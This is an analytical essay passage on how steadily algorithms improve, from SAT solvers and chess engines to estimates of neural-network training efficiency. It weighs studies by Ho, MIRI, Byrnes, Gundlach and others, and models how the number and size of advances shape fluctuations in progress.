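New solvers on the old computer did slightly better than old solvers on the new one, so Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware. But combining new solvers with new hardware produced a larger gain than the sum of their separate gains. Compared with the best old combination, which solved 73 problems, a new computer alone adds 20, a new solver alone adds 33, and both together add 122. Grasp, a solver from 1996, gained only three problems from 20 years of better hardware. Of the new solvers, MapleSat, from 2019, solved the fewest problems on the old computer and the most on the new one. Part of the apparent algorithmic progress on a modern computer therefore comes from software that makes good use of modern hardware.

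In *The SAT Museum*, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) measured progress between these endpoints by running winning solvers from 30 years of competitions on identical computers, using problems from six competitions. The gain was small in most years, with a larger jump every three to five years. One jump came around 2006, after solvers began to simplify the formula before searching for an answer. A second appears in 2016 on older problems, but in 2019 on problems from 2021 and 2022.

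Some prominent SAT researchers have claimed that their field has had no major breakthrough in almost two decades. Biere and colleagues dispute this, but acknowledge that they organise or enter the solver competitions and so have an interest in showing progress. Developers also tune their solvers on problems from earlier competitions. That probably can't explain all of the measured progress, because recent solvers also do best on problems from 2002, which their developers are unlikely to have used for tuning.

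### How averaging smooths progress

These results are compatible with Grace's smooth curves. Suppose a benchmark contains 100 problems, and each becomes a thousand times faster to solve once, at a random time within a 20-year period. A user who cares about a single problem sees no progress for years and then a thousandfold gain. The benchmark's geometric mean speedup, however, doubles every two years on average. In a typical two-year period, between 7 and 13 problems speed up, so the mean grows between 1.6-fold and 2.5-fold. With 1,852 problems, as in the CPLEX test, the typical range narrows to between 1.9-fold and 2.1-fold.

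A large benchmark can therefore show a nearly perfect doubling trend even though solving speed never doubles on any single problem. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* also attributes the steady progress of optimization solvers partly to averaging over problems of varying difficulty.

The calculation assumes that problems improve independently, but one idea, such as cutting planes or simplifying formulas in advance, can speed up many problems at once and make the average jump too. The wide differences between solver versions suggest that this happens often. A company that uses a solver for many unrelated tasks will see roughly the average benchmark speedup, while one that depends on a single type of problem may see no gain for a decade.

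### Chess, Go and factoring

Records for game programs go back even further, but they measure playing strength, which does not translate directly into computing power. Chess uses Elo ratings, in which a player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score about 64% of the points. Grace found that the best programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and that hardware contributed roughly half of the gain.

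That leaves about 25 points a year for software. How much computing power this equals depends on how many points a program gains when its computer becomes twice as fast. If it gains 60, a figure from chess forums that Grace considers roughly consistent with her data, software progress has a two-year factor of 1.8. But the gain from a doubling shrinks as computers get faster. According to a commenter on *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, a forum post, it falls from about 300 points on very slow machines to about 30 after ten doublings. The same 25 points a year would then equal a two-year factor of 1.1 on the very slow machines, well below the hypothesised range, and 3.2 after ten doublings, just above it.

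The yearly ratings rose fairly smoothly from 1985 to 2007, but progress was less even after that. In one rating list that holds hardware constant, almost all the progress between 2006 and 2013 came from two new versions of a single program, Rybka, while twelve other changes of leader added little. A second list has just one jump, at the end of 2008, when its organisers adopted faster computers and a new version of Rybka at about the same time. Anyone with only that list could easily mistake a hardware upgrade for an algorithmic breakthrough.

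The forum post proposes an experiment to separate better software from software that merely suits larger computers. It would measure how little computing power a modern engine needs to beat an old engine running on old hardware, and how much an old engine needs to beat a modern one running on modern hardware. If the modern engine needed only 1% of the old computer's power, and the old engine needed 10,000 times the modern computer's power, software progress would be 100-fold by the first measure and 10,000-fold by the second. Over 25 years, those invented figures would mean improvement by a factor of 1.4 or 2.1 every two years.

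A commenter who had already tested modern engines at older hardware speeds estimated that algorithms account for about 70% of progress over 25 years. He reasoned that the engine Stockfish gained 700 points in about eight years on constant hardware, while faster hardware would have added 375. The 375 figure is doubtful because he assumed 70 points per doubling and hardware that became 400 times faster, which implies about 600 points and an almost even split. Another commenter objected that the 700 points come from games between versions of Stockfish, which exaggerate the gain.

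Neural networks complicate the comparison further. A modern engine may play well on an old computer only because its developers trained it on far more powerful ones, and a fair test would have to count that training.

Programs for the board game Go improved by about one stone a year for three decades, where a stone is one step of handicap. Grace notes that progress was uneven in the Ing challenge, in which programs played strong young humans. The winning handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but did not change during a separate three-year period. Her data end in 2013, before neural networks transformed computer Go. A commenter on the chess post reports that KataGo, a neural network program, plays at a strong amateur level on a single processor core even when it simulates only one continuation per move, and claims that older programs cannot match this even on large computer clusters.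 If so, extrapolating one stone a year would not have predicted the most important change in the field.

Factoring records look steadier still. Since the 1970s, the largest number that mathematicians have factored has grown from about 20 digits to 222, or 5.5 digits a year. But the computation used for each record has increased about 10,000-fold since 1990. Over 20 years that is a factor of 2.5 every two years, so the record could have risen considerably even without better algorithms, and we can't infer a rate of algorithmic progress from the number of digits alone.

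### Textbook algorithms and problem size

All these fields attracted attention because people were making progress in them. Sherry and Thompson tried to cover algorithms more systematically in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021). They compiled 113 families of algorithms from 57 textbooks, with each family containing the algorithms that solve one problem, such as sorting a list. They then searched more than 1,100 papers for improvements since 1940.

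They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if it reduced the worst-case time complexity, which describes how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, n. When the input doubles, an O(n²) algorithm takes about four times as many steps, while an O(n) algorithm takes about twice as many. For each family, they divided the number of steps the first algorithm takes by the number the latest one takes, and spread the gain evenly over the years between them.

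| Input size | Median improvement per year | Two-year factor | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 6% | 1.1 | 18% |
| One million | 15% | 1.3 | 30% |
| One billion | 28% | 1.6 | 43% |

Just under half of the algorithm families showed little or no improvement, even at large problem sizes, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, or over 120-fold every two years. Because rates vary so widely, a typical rate is a poor predictor of any particular family's rate.

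Even a single family's average is misleading, because its gains come in rare steps. Families averaged only 1.44 improvements after their first algorithm. In the 1970s, 34% of known families improved, and the share fell later. If those improvements were spread evenly over the decade, with one per family, about 7% of families improved in any two-year period, and the two-year factor for the rest was exactly 1.

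#### A gain of 15-fold or 4 million-fold

In nearest-neighbour search, which finds the stored item most similar to a given one, the gain from a better algorithm depends heavily on the number of stored items, n. The obvious method compares the given item with every stored item, which takes about n steps. A better method organises the stored items so that each step rules out about half of those that remain, which takes about log₂n steps. The gain is therefore about n/log₂n, which grows with n.

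| Stored items | Steps, old method | Steps, new method | Gain | Two-year factor if this is the only gain in 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 7 | 15 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 13 | 750 | 1.4 |
| 1 million | 1 million | 20 | 50,000 | 1.7 |
| 100 million | 100 million | 27 | 3.8 million | 2.1 |

The first and last gains match those that Sherry and Thompson report for this family. The same discovery therefore gives an average rate below the hypothesised range for small collections and close to a doubling every two years for large ones. The gain can also grow without any new discovery. If a company's collection grows from 10,000 items to a million, the better method's advantage increases 67-fold. Larger computers and cheaper storage make larger collections practical, so hardware progress raises the measured gain from old algorithms.

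The effect is most extreme when an algorithm avoids exponential growth in the number of steps. MIT's *How quickly do algorithms improve?* compares problems with exponential growth to guessing the combination of a lock, where each additional ten-digit dial makes the task ten times longer. For ten items, a method that takes 2ⁿ steps and one that takes n³ steps both need about 1,000. For 100 items, the first needs about 10³⁰ steps and the second needs a million. If hardware speed doubled every two years for 40 years, the first method could handle only 20 more items.

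Large gains can also come in quick succession and then stop. The maximum subarray problem is to find the stretch of a list with the largest sum. Ulf Grenander's first method, from 1977, took O(n³) steps. By 1982 three improvements had reduced this to O(n), a trillionfold gain for a list of a million numbers. The complexity has not improved since.

Sherry and Thompson ignore constant factors, so an algorithm that takes 4n steps counts the same as one that takes n. This could exaggerate progress, because some algorithms, including certain ones for matrix multiplication, are fast in theory but have such large constants that nobody uses them. For about 65% of the algorithm families, they could reconstruct the exact number of steps, and the gains were almost the same.

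Their definition also leaves out most of the progress in solvers. It excludes approximate methods and parallel computing, and treats a change from one exponential algorithm to another as no gain. Every known method for SAT and mixed-integer problems takes exponential time in the worst case. Solvers became faster by exploiting patterns in practical problems, so a study of worst cases would miss almost all of the 50-fold gain that Koch and colleagues measured.

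### Selection of fast and steady fields

The choice of fields affects both the average rate of progress and how steady it looks. According to *Algorithmic progress in language models*, published estimates often correspond to doubling the available computing power every one to two years, although some fields stagnate. Growth at that rate gives two-year factors of 2 to 4, well above the medians of 1.1 to 1.6 in the textbook sample. Part of the difference comes from the sample's narrow definition of an improvement, but researchers are also more likely to publish measurements of fields that are advancing quickly.

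Some of the highest rates come from people with a reason to choose high ones. Grace cites a report advocating scientific simulation that credits algorithms with a ten-million-fold speedup of one type of physics calculation between 1970 and 1995, or 3.6-fold every two years. Another example is a production-planning problem that became about twice as fast to solve every year from 1988 to 2003. She expects competitions planned in advance to give more reliable rates than examples chosen afterwards. But competitions are also biased, because developers concentrate on whatever the organisers measure. Developers also have aims other than speed. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025) describes a new tool for finding errors in solvers, which may help developers a great deal without affecting the results of any speed test.

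Long records are probably also biased towards fields that improved through many moderate gains. A commenter on the chess post argues that chess has an unusually long history because nobody solved it with one great advance. When a single discovery makes a problem easy, as happened with the maximum subarray problem, researchers soon stop holding contests and publishing yearly results. The smooth curves in long records may therefore understate how unevenly algorithms improve in general.

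## Estimates of how fast neural networks get cheaper to train

Measuring the progress of neural networks is harder than timing a solver. Developers train a network by showing it examples and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, note that no formula generally gives the number of training steps a network needs to reach a given performance. Researchers therefore use networks that developers have already trained to infer how much less computation training requires.

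### Fixing a level of performance

The most direct method is to choose a level of performance and find the least computation needed to reach it in different years. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Their target was the accuracy that AlexNet, a 2012 network, achieved on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They rebuilt 15 popular open-source networks and found that by 2019 the best one could match AlexNet with 44 times less computation. The computation needed therefore halved about every 16 months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 every two years.

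The estimated saving depends heavily on the chosen performance target. An old method can reach an easy target with a little extra computation, so newer methods seem to save little. The old method might need almost unlimited computation to reach a hard target, so the saving seems enormous. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that Hernandez and Brown's estimate could change by about a factor of ten, depending on the target. Estimates of progress in mixed-integer solvers have the same problem.

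### Fitting a scaling law with a time term

Researchers can use many more networks if they compare models of different quality. To do this they need a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of data it was trained on. *Algorithmic progress in language models* adds the date to a well-known law of this kind:

- L = E + (A / N^α) × e^(−p(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) × e^(−q(Y − Y₀))

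Here L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. N is the number of parameters, D the amount of training text, Y the year and Y₀ a reference year. E is the error that would remain however large the model and its training data became. The other letters are constants estimated from the data. Among them, p and q determine how fast better methods reduce the other two parts of the loss.

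In this law, a newer model performs like an older one with more parameters and more data. The number of parameters N needed for a given loss halves every α × ln 2 / p years, and the amount of data D halves every β × ln 2 / q years. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so the two savings multiply, and the number of halvings per year is the sum of the two rates. As a hypothetical example, if better methods halved the parameters needed every 24 months and the data every 12 months, the computation needed would halve every 8 months.

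Erdil and Besiroglu had already used a similar approach for image recognition and estimated that the computation needed halves every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. For language models, the 2024 paper used about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and reported a halving time of about eight months, with a 90% interval of roughly 2 to 22 months. That interval covers many versions of the law. The researchers' preferred version gives 6.1 months, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3.

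Later publications often give a narrower range. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites the language-model result as 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study for an improvement of roughly two to six times a year, which corresponds to halving times of 4.6 to 12 months. A forecaster who relies on either range will be more confident than the full interval justifies.

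The law also cannot show fluctuation, because p and q stay the same for the whole period. If methods improved tenfold in one year and not at all in the next three, fitting a constant rate would give an improvement of about 1.8-fold every year. Besides their before-and-after test, which had little statistical power, the researchers tried versions of the law in which the exponents α and β change over time. These versions predicted new data almost as well as the preferred one, so the data give little basis for choosing between different descriptions of progress.

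If the estimated rate held from 2014 to 2023, better methods made training 22,000 times more efficient over that period. The paper cautions that its data contain no direct example of a gain even half that large.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

The language-model paper measured how well models predict text, but developers now care more about how well they answer questions and solve problems. Benchmarks for these abilities usually become too easy within a year or two, which makes it difficult to compare models over long periods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability, which makes it possible to compare two models even if they have never been tested on the same benchmark.

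They next assumed that capability depends on training computation F as follows:

- capability = k × ln F + b

The slope k is the gain in capability from more computation, and b represents the quality of the training methods. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation differ in size but share training methods. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, every year.

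The estimate of k uses only 12 models, four from each generation. Using one generation at a time gives yearly factors of 5 for the first Llama generation, 4 for Llama 2 and 20 for Llama 3.1, with confidence intervals that together run from 1 to 50. Over two years, the factors of 4 and 20 compound to 16 and 400. This 25-fold gap comes entirely from which generation the researchers used to measure the effect of computation, since the period and the models being explained are the same.

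The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* in 2025. It returns to the simpler method of fixing a level of performance. Using models from 2023 to 2025, it sets 13 thresholds on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each threshold, it fits a line to the models that reached it with less computation than any earlier model. The median estimate is that the computation needed falls 16-fold per year, and an average weighted by judgement is about 60-fold.

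The full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reports rates at individual thresholds ranging from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. Of the eight thresholds where at least five models set a record, six have rates between 9-fold and 26-fold a year. The 30,000-fold rate is partly an accident of timing. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach that threshold, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with an estimated tenth of the computation, although training had not become ten times more efficient in that week. Without Grok 3, the rate would still exceed 3,000-fold a year, so other models also contribute to it.

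Allowing for such problems and for earlier research, MIRI's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost of inference, or running a finished model. From April 2024 to late 2025, the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for the best-value models. To isolate algorithmic progress, the paper looked only at models that anyone can download and run, since competition should keep the margins on them low. It then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left a saving of about threefold a year.

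Anson Ho, who led both the 2024 language-model paper and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, has since reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI. His best guess is that training becomes ten times more efficient each year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. The review also lists a 2025 estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker of threefold a year, with a 95% interval of 2 to 40. Published ranges have not narrowed much since then. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on whether governments can restrain advanced AI, cites rates from 3-fold to 60-fold.

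The table shows the main estimates on the same scale, with intervals in brackets. The two-year factors assume that the yearly rate lasts for two years, although the records for several of MIRI's thresholds cover less than one year.

| Estimate | Quantity measured | Period | Yearly factor | Two-year factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Training to match AlexNet | 2012–19 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
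| Erdil and Besiroglu | Training, image recognition | From 2012 to about 2022 | 2.5 (1.4–8) | 6.3 (1.9–64) |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Training, text prediction | 2012–23 | 2.8 (1.5–64) | 8 (2.1–4,100) |
| Ho and colleagues | Training, most capable models | Up to 2025 | 6 (1–50) | 36 (1–2,500) |
| Ho and colleagues | Training, most efficient models | Up to 2025 | 9 (3–40) | 81 (9–1,600) |
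| MIRI | Training, catching up with a capability | 2023–25 | 16 to 60 | 256 to 3,600 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of inference | 2024–25 | 5 to 10 | 25 to 100 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Algorithmic part of inference savings | 2024–25 | 3 | 9 |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | Recent years | 10 (2–50) | 100 (4–2,500) |

Only the oldest estimate has a two-year factor between 1.5 and 3, so neural networks have probably become cheaper to train much faster than a trend of doubling every two years would imply. The estimates can't be used to tell how steady the progress was, because every row is an average over several years or models.

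### Why the estimates differ

Much of the spread comes from studies measuring different things. MIRI measured catch-up, which is how quickly developers can reproduce an existing capability with less computation. Forecasting the best future models instead requires an estimate of how much capability better methods add at the frontier. Catching up may be easier, since later developers know that the capability is achievable and can train on the output of existing models. A commenter on MIRI's post suggests separate rates even for catching up, because some leading models, such as Grok 3, were trained with a lot of computation to make up for inefficient methods. But removing Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model lowers MIRI's weighted average only from about 60 to 44 and leaves the median at 16.

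Distillation, in which a new model learns from an existing one, makes it harder to measure how much computation training takes. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the abilities of a larger one, BERT, but took only 3% of the computation to train. A company that can already use BERT therefore needs about 33 times less computation, but one that has to train both models needs 103% of BERT's computation and saves nothing. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models, whereas MIRI included them.

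Most of these studies also count better training data as algorithmic progress. Developers now filter their data much more carefully and pay experts to write some of it. Ho doubts that changes in model design alone could cut the computation needed tenfold every year. At that rate, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 would use computation a million times more efficiently than GPT-2, which OpenAI released almost six years earlier, yet their designs do not look that different. He thinks better data explains much of the gap, but is unsure whether the figures support this.

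Training and inference costs can also move in opposite directions. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, which can improve a small model's results without more training. MIRI compares two Alibaba models released 7.5 months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, performs better and took about a tenth of the computation to train, equivalent to a 40-fold reduction per year. However, it costs more to run because it uses many more tokens in its answers.

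Developers also differ in efficiency. *Is there "Secret Sauce'' in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates the progress that all developers share from the advantages of individual companies. Shared progress made computation 7.5 times as efficient over the whole sample, while developers' own technologies produced up to a 61-fold difference in the computation needed for the same capability. If an inefficient company releases a model and an efficient company then releases another, the data will show a burst of progress even if neither company has improved. Laws with a single time term do not account for these differences. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could seriously bias the 2024 language-model estimate, and Ho accepts that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

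Benchmarks can also make newer models look more efficient than they are, because developers train their models to do well on popular tests and test questions sometimes end up in the training data. Studies that measure text prediction instead avoid some of this bias, but they miss much of what reasoning training adds.

The rate also depends on the level of performance, even within a single study. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching the highest scores on a test of graduate-level science questions fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell 1.7-fold. Both rates cover roughly the same period, so the difference doesn't show that progress sped up. Prices can also fall because of competition, which the researchers suspect caused a sudden drop in the price of mid-range scores.

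### Whether similar numbers describe the same process

Three well-known estimates are close to each other. *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives a halving time of eight months for training. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has guessed that efficiency improves about fourfold a year, or a halving every six months. The threefold yearly saving in inference implies about 7.5 months. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, published in 2026, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that this agreement is misleading because the numbers describe three different processes.

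He thinks the eight-month figure mostly reflects methods whose advantage grows with scale. Suppose developers switch to a new network design that saves ten times as much at 2025's computing scale as at 2018's. If they then train larger models but invent nothing else, a law with a time term will still show a further tenfold gain from algorithms over those seven years, or 1.9-fold every two years.

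Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figure counts some hardware gains twice. When a company adds chips to a training run, communication between them can reduce the share of their peak speed that the run uses, for instance from 60% to 40%. Engineers may then restore it to 60%, a 1.5-fold improvement. Treating this as algorithmic progress and multiplying it by the growth in computing power would count it twice, because that growth already assumes the new chips run at their usual efficiency. A commenter's list of large training runs supports part of this argument. The share of peak speed used was 30% in 2019, 55% in one run in 2024 and 39% in another in 2025, with no strong upward trend.

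Byrnes attributes the inference figure mainly to distillation, since better large models let developers make better small ones. He estimates that the core learning method has improved less than tenfold since 2018, not counting the switch to the transformer and one correction to how developers balance model size and data. That is about 30% a year, or 1.7-fold every two years. He stresses that he is not an expert and has never trained a language model.

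The definition of an algorithm makes a large difference here. Byrnes discusses nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs about 600 times less to train, seven years later. He suggests one possible breakdown of the saving:

| Source of the saving | Factor over seven years | Two-year factor |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 1.7 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 1.6 |
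| Software tuned to the hardware | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Better data | 8 | 1.8 |
| Everything except hardware | 100 | 3.7 |
| Total | 600 | 6.2 |

These factors are guesses, but they show how one well-documented saving can give a two-year rate of 1.6 or 3.7, depending on whether data and software tuning count as algorithmic progress.

The best reply to Byrnes on the eight-month figure comes from a commenter who points out that the data contain many models trained after 2018 at different scales. If later models were no better than earlier ones trained with the same amount of computation, the fitted law should show no progress. Byrnes agrees that later models are much better at equal computation and says the dispute is about how much better. The commenter concedes that larger models tend to be newer, which makes the effects of size and date hard to separate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence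 Explosion* treats the similar rates for training and inference as agreement between two measurements, but two unrelated processes could also have similar average rates.

On balance, the scale problem seems real. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares these studies to how economists measure productivity, as the part of growth that known inputs do not explain. According to the paper, the usual law is misspecified because methods have improved more for large training runs than for small ones. Ho broadly accepts this point about his own paper, though he notes that the supporting evidence is extrapolated a long way from small experiments.

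This effect would make algorithmic progress appear to fluctuate whenever the growth of computing power changes. In the experiments Ho describes, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older type of network in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. If that pattern continued and training computation grew fivefold a year, the advantage would double every year without any new invention. If computation only doubled each year, the advantage would grow by a third a year. A forecaster could then think research had slowed when only spending on chips had.

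### Whether the rate has changed

No dataset yet shows how the rate of progress for neural networks in general varies from year to year. Newer studies in the table give higher estimates than older ones, which might mean that progress has sped up. But the newer studies also use different tests, include more of the training done after a model's initial training on text, and in MIRI's case measure catch-up. Ho thinks progress may have sped up in recent years but is unsure.

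These estimates are too imprecise to measure yearly variation in progress. Even the preferred version of the language-model law has an error of about 0.5 in the logarithm of the average yearly gain, if its interval is treated as roughly normal. If true progress had a volatility of 0.3, the average over 11 years would vary by only 0.09, so the measurement error is about six times as large as that variation.

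Estimates over shorter periods are less certain. When data points are spread evenly over time, the error in a fitted slope is inversely proportional to the 1.5th power of the period's length, so a one-year slope would be about 36 times as uncertain as an 11-year one. Refitting the language-model law without transformers, which removed a little under half the data, was enough to make the result too uncertain to be useful. The 90% interval for the doubling time ran from −11.7 to 8.0 months, and a negative doubling time means that models were becoming less efficient.

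For a halving time of eight months, fluctuations of the hypothesised relative size would give a range of about 5 to 14 months. That range lies well within the published interval of 2 to 22 months, so the data are compatible with fluctuations of that size, with much smaller ones and with larger ones.

Comparing periods within one study removes some of the differences in method. When MIRI's analysis starts in July 2024 instead of March 2023, the median rate rises from 16-fold to 17-fold, and the weighted average from about 60-fold to 70-fold. This gives no sign of a large change, but the two analyses share most of their data. Higher capability thresholds have somewhat faster rates, but models also reached them later, so a recent acceleration can't be distinguished from faster progress at higher levels of capability.

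The strongest sign of a change comes from capability, which depends on computation as well as methods. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of leading models grew by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. They think the spread of reasoning models probably explains why capability rose faster than expected after September 2024, but the estimated change in growth rate came several months before the first of these models.

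Their formula gives a rough idea of what this might mean for algorithms. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computation used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. With a k of 0.168, that growth adds 0.27 units of capability a year. Better methods would then account for the remaining 0.08 units a year before the break and 0.42 after it, so the yearly saving in computation would have risen from 1.6-fold to 12-fold. The logarithmic rate of algorithmic progress would have increased fivefold while the growth in capability doubled, because computation accounted for most of that growth before the break.

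This calculation depends heavily on its assumptions. If k is 0.12, the value from Llama 3.1, the saving instead rises from about 4-fold to 62-fold. If the growth of computation also changed in 2024, the split would be wrong in both periods. The break itself may not be real. When Ho and colleagues tested their method on artificial data with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average. In the real data, the measured change fell just short of the twofold threshold they had set for detecting an acceleration.

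A better record exists for one very small task. In the NanoGPT speedrun, which began in May 2024, contributors compete to train a small version of GPT-2 to a fixed loss in the least time. The target and the training text stay the same, which avoids most of the problems described above. A commenter on Byrnes's post reports that progress over calendar time has been very uneven. However, the contest measures training time, so part of the gain comes from software that uses the chips better. One 9% gain came from updating a software library. The pace also depends on when contributors work on the task, so the record is weak evidence of how unevenly methods for large models improve.

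## Whether progress comes from many small advances or a few large ones

How steadily a technology improves depends partly on how many advances contribute and how much they differ in size. With many small advances, good and bad luck mostly cancel out within a few years, but if a few large ones make up most of the gain, growth in any period depends on whether one happens to arrive then.

### How the number of advances affects growth

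Suppose a technology improves through advances of equal size that arrive independently and at random, with an average of N every two years. For performance to double in an average two-year period, each advance must multiply it by 2^(1/N). The number that arrive follows a Poisson distribution, which has a standard deviation of √N. One standard deviation either side of the average therefore gives a two-year factor between

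- 2^(1 − 1/√N) and 2^(1 + 1/√N)

If a period has four advances on average, each one raises performance by 19%. Performance then grows 1.4-fold in a slow period with two advances and 2.8-fold in a fast one with six. The next table gives the range for other averages.

| Average number of advances in two years | Gain from each | Typical two-year factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.0–4.0 |
| 4 | 19% | 1.4–2.8 |
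| 10 | 7% | 1.6–2.5 |
| 25 | 3% | 1.7–2.3 |
| 100 | 0.7% | 1.9–2.1 |

Three to six equal advances every two years would produce roughly the hypothesised range of 1.5 to 3. The volatility of 0.3 used earlier corresponds to 2.7 advances every two years, each worth 30%.

Real advances differ in size, which makes progress less steady. To allow for this, an analyst can measure each advance by x, the logarithm of the factor by which it improves performance, and calculate

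- effective number = (sum of all x)² / (sum of all x²)

The effective number of advances is the number of equal advances that would make progress fluctuate as much as the unequal ones do. Suppose 100 advances arrive in an average two-year period. If 20 of them contribute 80% of the logarithmic gain, the effective number is 31, and the two-year factor typically ranges from 1.8 to 2.3. If one advance contributes half of the gain and the other 99 are all tiny, the effective number is only four.

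In that last case, growth is also lopsided. Breakthroughs arrive once every two years on average, but there is a 37% chance that none arrives in a given two-year period, and performance then grows only 1.4-fold. There is also a 37% chance of one breakthrough and a doubling of performance, an 18% chance of two breakthroughs and 2.8-fold growth, and an 8% chance of three or more breakthroughs and at least fourfold growth.

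The calculation assumes that advances are independent. If funding rises and falls, or one discovery makes several others possible, advances will cluster and growth will fluctuate more than the effective number implies.

### What single innovations contributed to language models

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to break down the 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency that *Algorithmic progress in language models* had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They began with ablation experiments on a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replacing one component at a time with an older version and measuring how much more computation the model then needed to reach the same loss.

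| Newer method | Older method | Saving in computation |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising values before each layer | Normalising them afterwards | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting parameters | Stochastic gradient descent, a simpler rule | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17-fold |
| RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalisation | Layer normalisation | 1.09-fold |
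| Newer schedules for the size of adjustments | Older schedules | Under 1.05-fold |

None of these changes halved the computation needed, and combining them saved less than expected from the separate results. Multiplying the separate estimates for four components gives a 3.55-fold saving, but a transformer with all four old versions needed only 1.33 times as much computation as the modern one. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an old component may perform worse in a modern transformer than in the one it was designed for, as a Model T engine might in a modern car. Replacing components one at a time may therefore exaggerate each one's contribution. The size of the gap is uncertain, because a comparison of individual training curves gives 2.7 instead of 1.33.

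Small, compatible improvements of this kind would make progress fairly steady. But they explain only a small part of the 22,000-fold gain, so the researchers looked for innovations that help more at larger scales.

#### The move from LSTMs to transformers

Before transformers appeared in 2017, many language models used long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which process text one piece at a time. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers in a range of sizes and fitted a power law to the best results from each. Transformers improved faster as computation increased. At the loss used in the ablation experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the modern transformer, and at a lower loss it needed 29 times as much. These are probably the experiments that Ho described, with revised figures. A modern transformer and one with the four older components improved at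 almost the same rate, so those components seem to make about the same difference at every scale.

The researchers then extended the fitted curves to the scale of leading models in 2023. They also calculated the effect of a change in how developers divide computation between model size and training data. A rule published by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 put most additional computation into larger models, while the "Chinchilla" rule of 2022 increases model size and data equally. Together with the smaller innovations, these changes give a 3,360-fold gain, made up of

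- 352-fold from replacing LSTMs with transformers (72% of the logarithmic gain)
- 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla rule (16%)
- 2.6-fold from everything else (12%)

One innovation accounts for 72% of the gain, so the effective number of advances is only about 1.8 in 11 years. If such advances arrived at random and took effect immediately, about seven in ten two-year periods would contain none.

The calculation leaves out better training data and better ways to split text into tokens, because the published estimates are so uncertain. Including them, as gains of roughly threefold and 1.7-fold, would lower the transformer's share to 60% and raise the effective number to 2.5. The transformer's share may also be too high because the researchers compared the transformer with the kind of basic LSTM available in 2012. They excluded later LSTM variants, which could have provided some of the gain in smaller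 steps.

The exact figures depend on extrapolating to the 2023 scale, which is tens of thousands of times larger than the largest experiment, so small errors in the fitted curves become very large. If the difference in how fast LSTMs and transformers improve with scale were 25% larger or smaller, the total gain could range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even with the curve fixed at a point within the experimental range. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule still account for most of the gain throughout that range. Better tuning could also have made the LSTMs improve faster with scale, since researchers have spent far more effort tuning large transformers.

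#### How a large advance can look smooth

When an advance helps more at larger scales, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method researchers use for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of "mixture of experts" transformers, in which only part of the network processes each token. Developers train each new model with more computation but otherwise change nothing. Compared with an LSTM, the series becomes 63% more efficient every year. Compared with an ordinary transformer, it is always about twice as efficient, so its rate of progress is zero.

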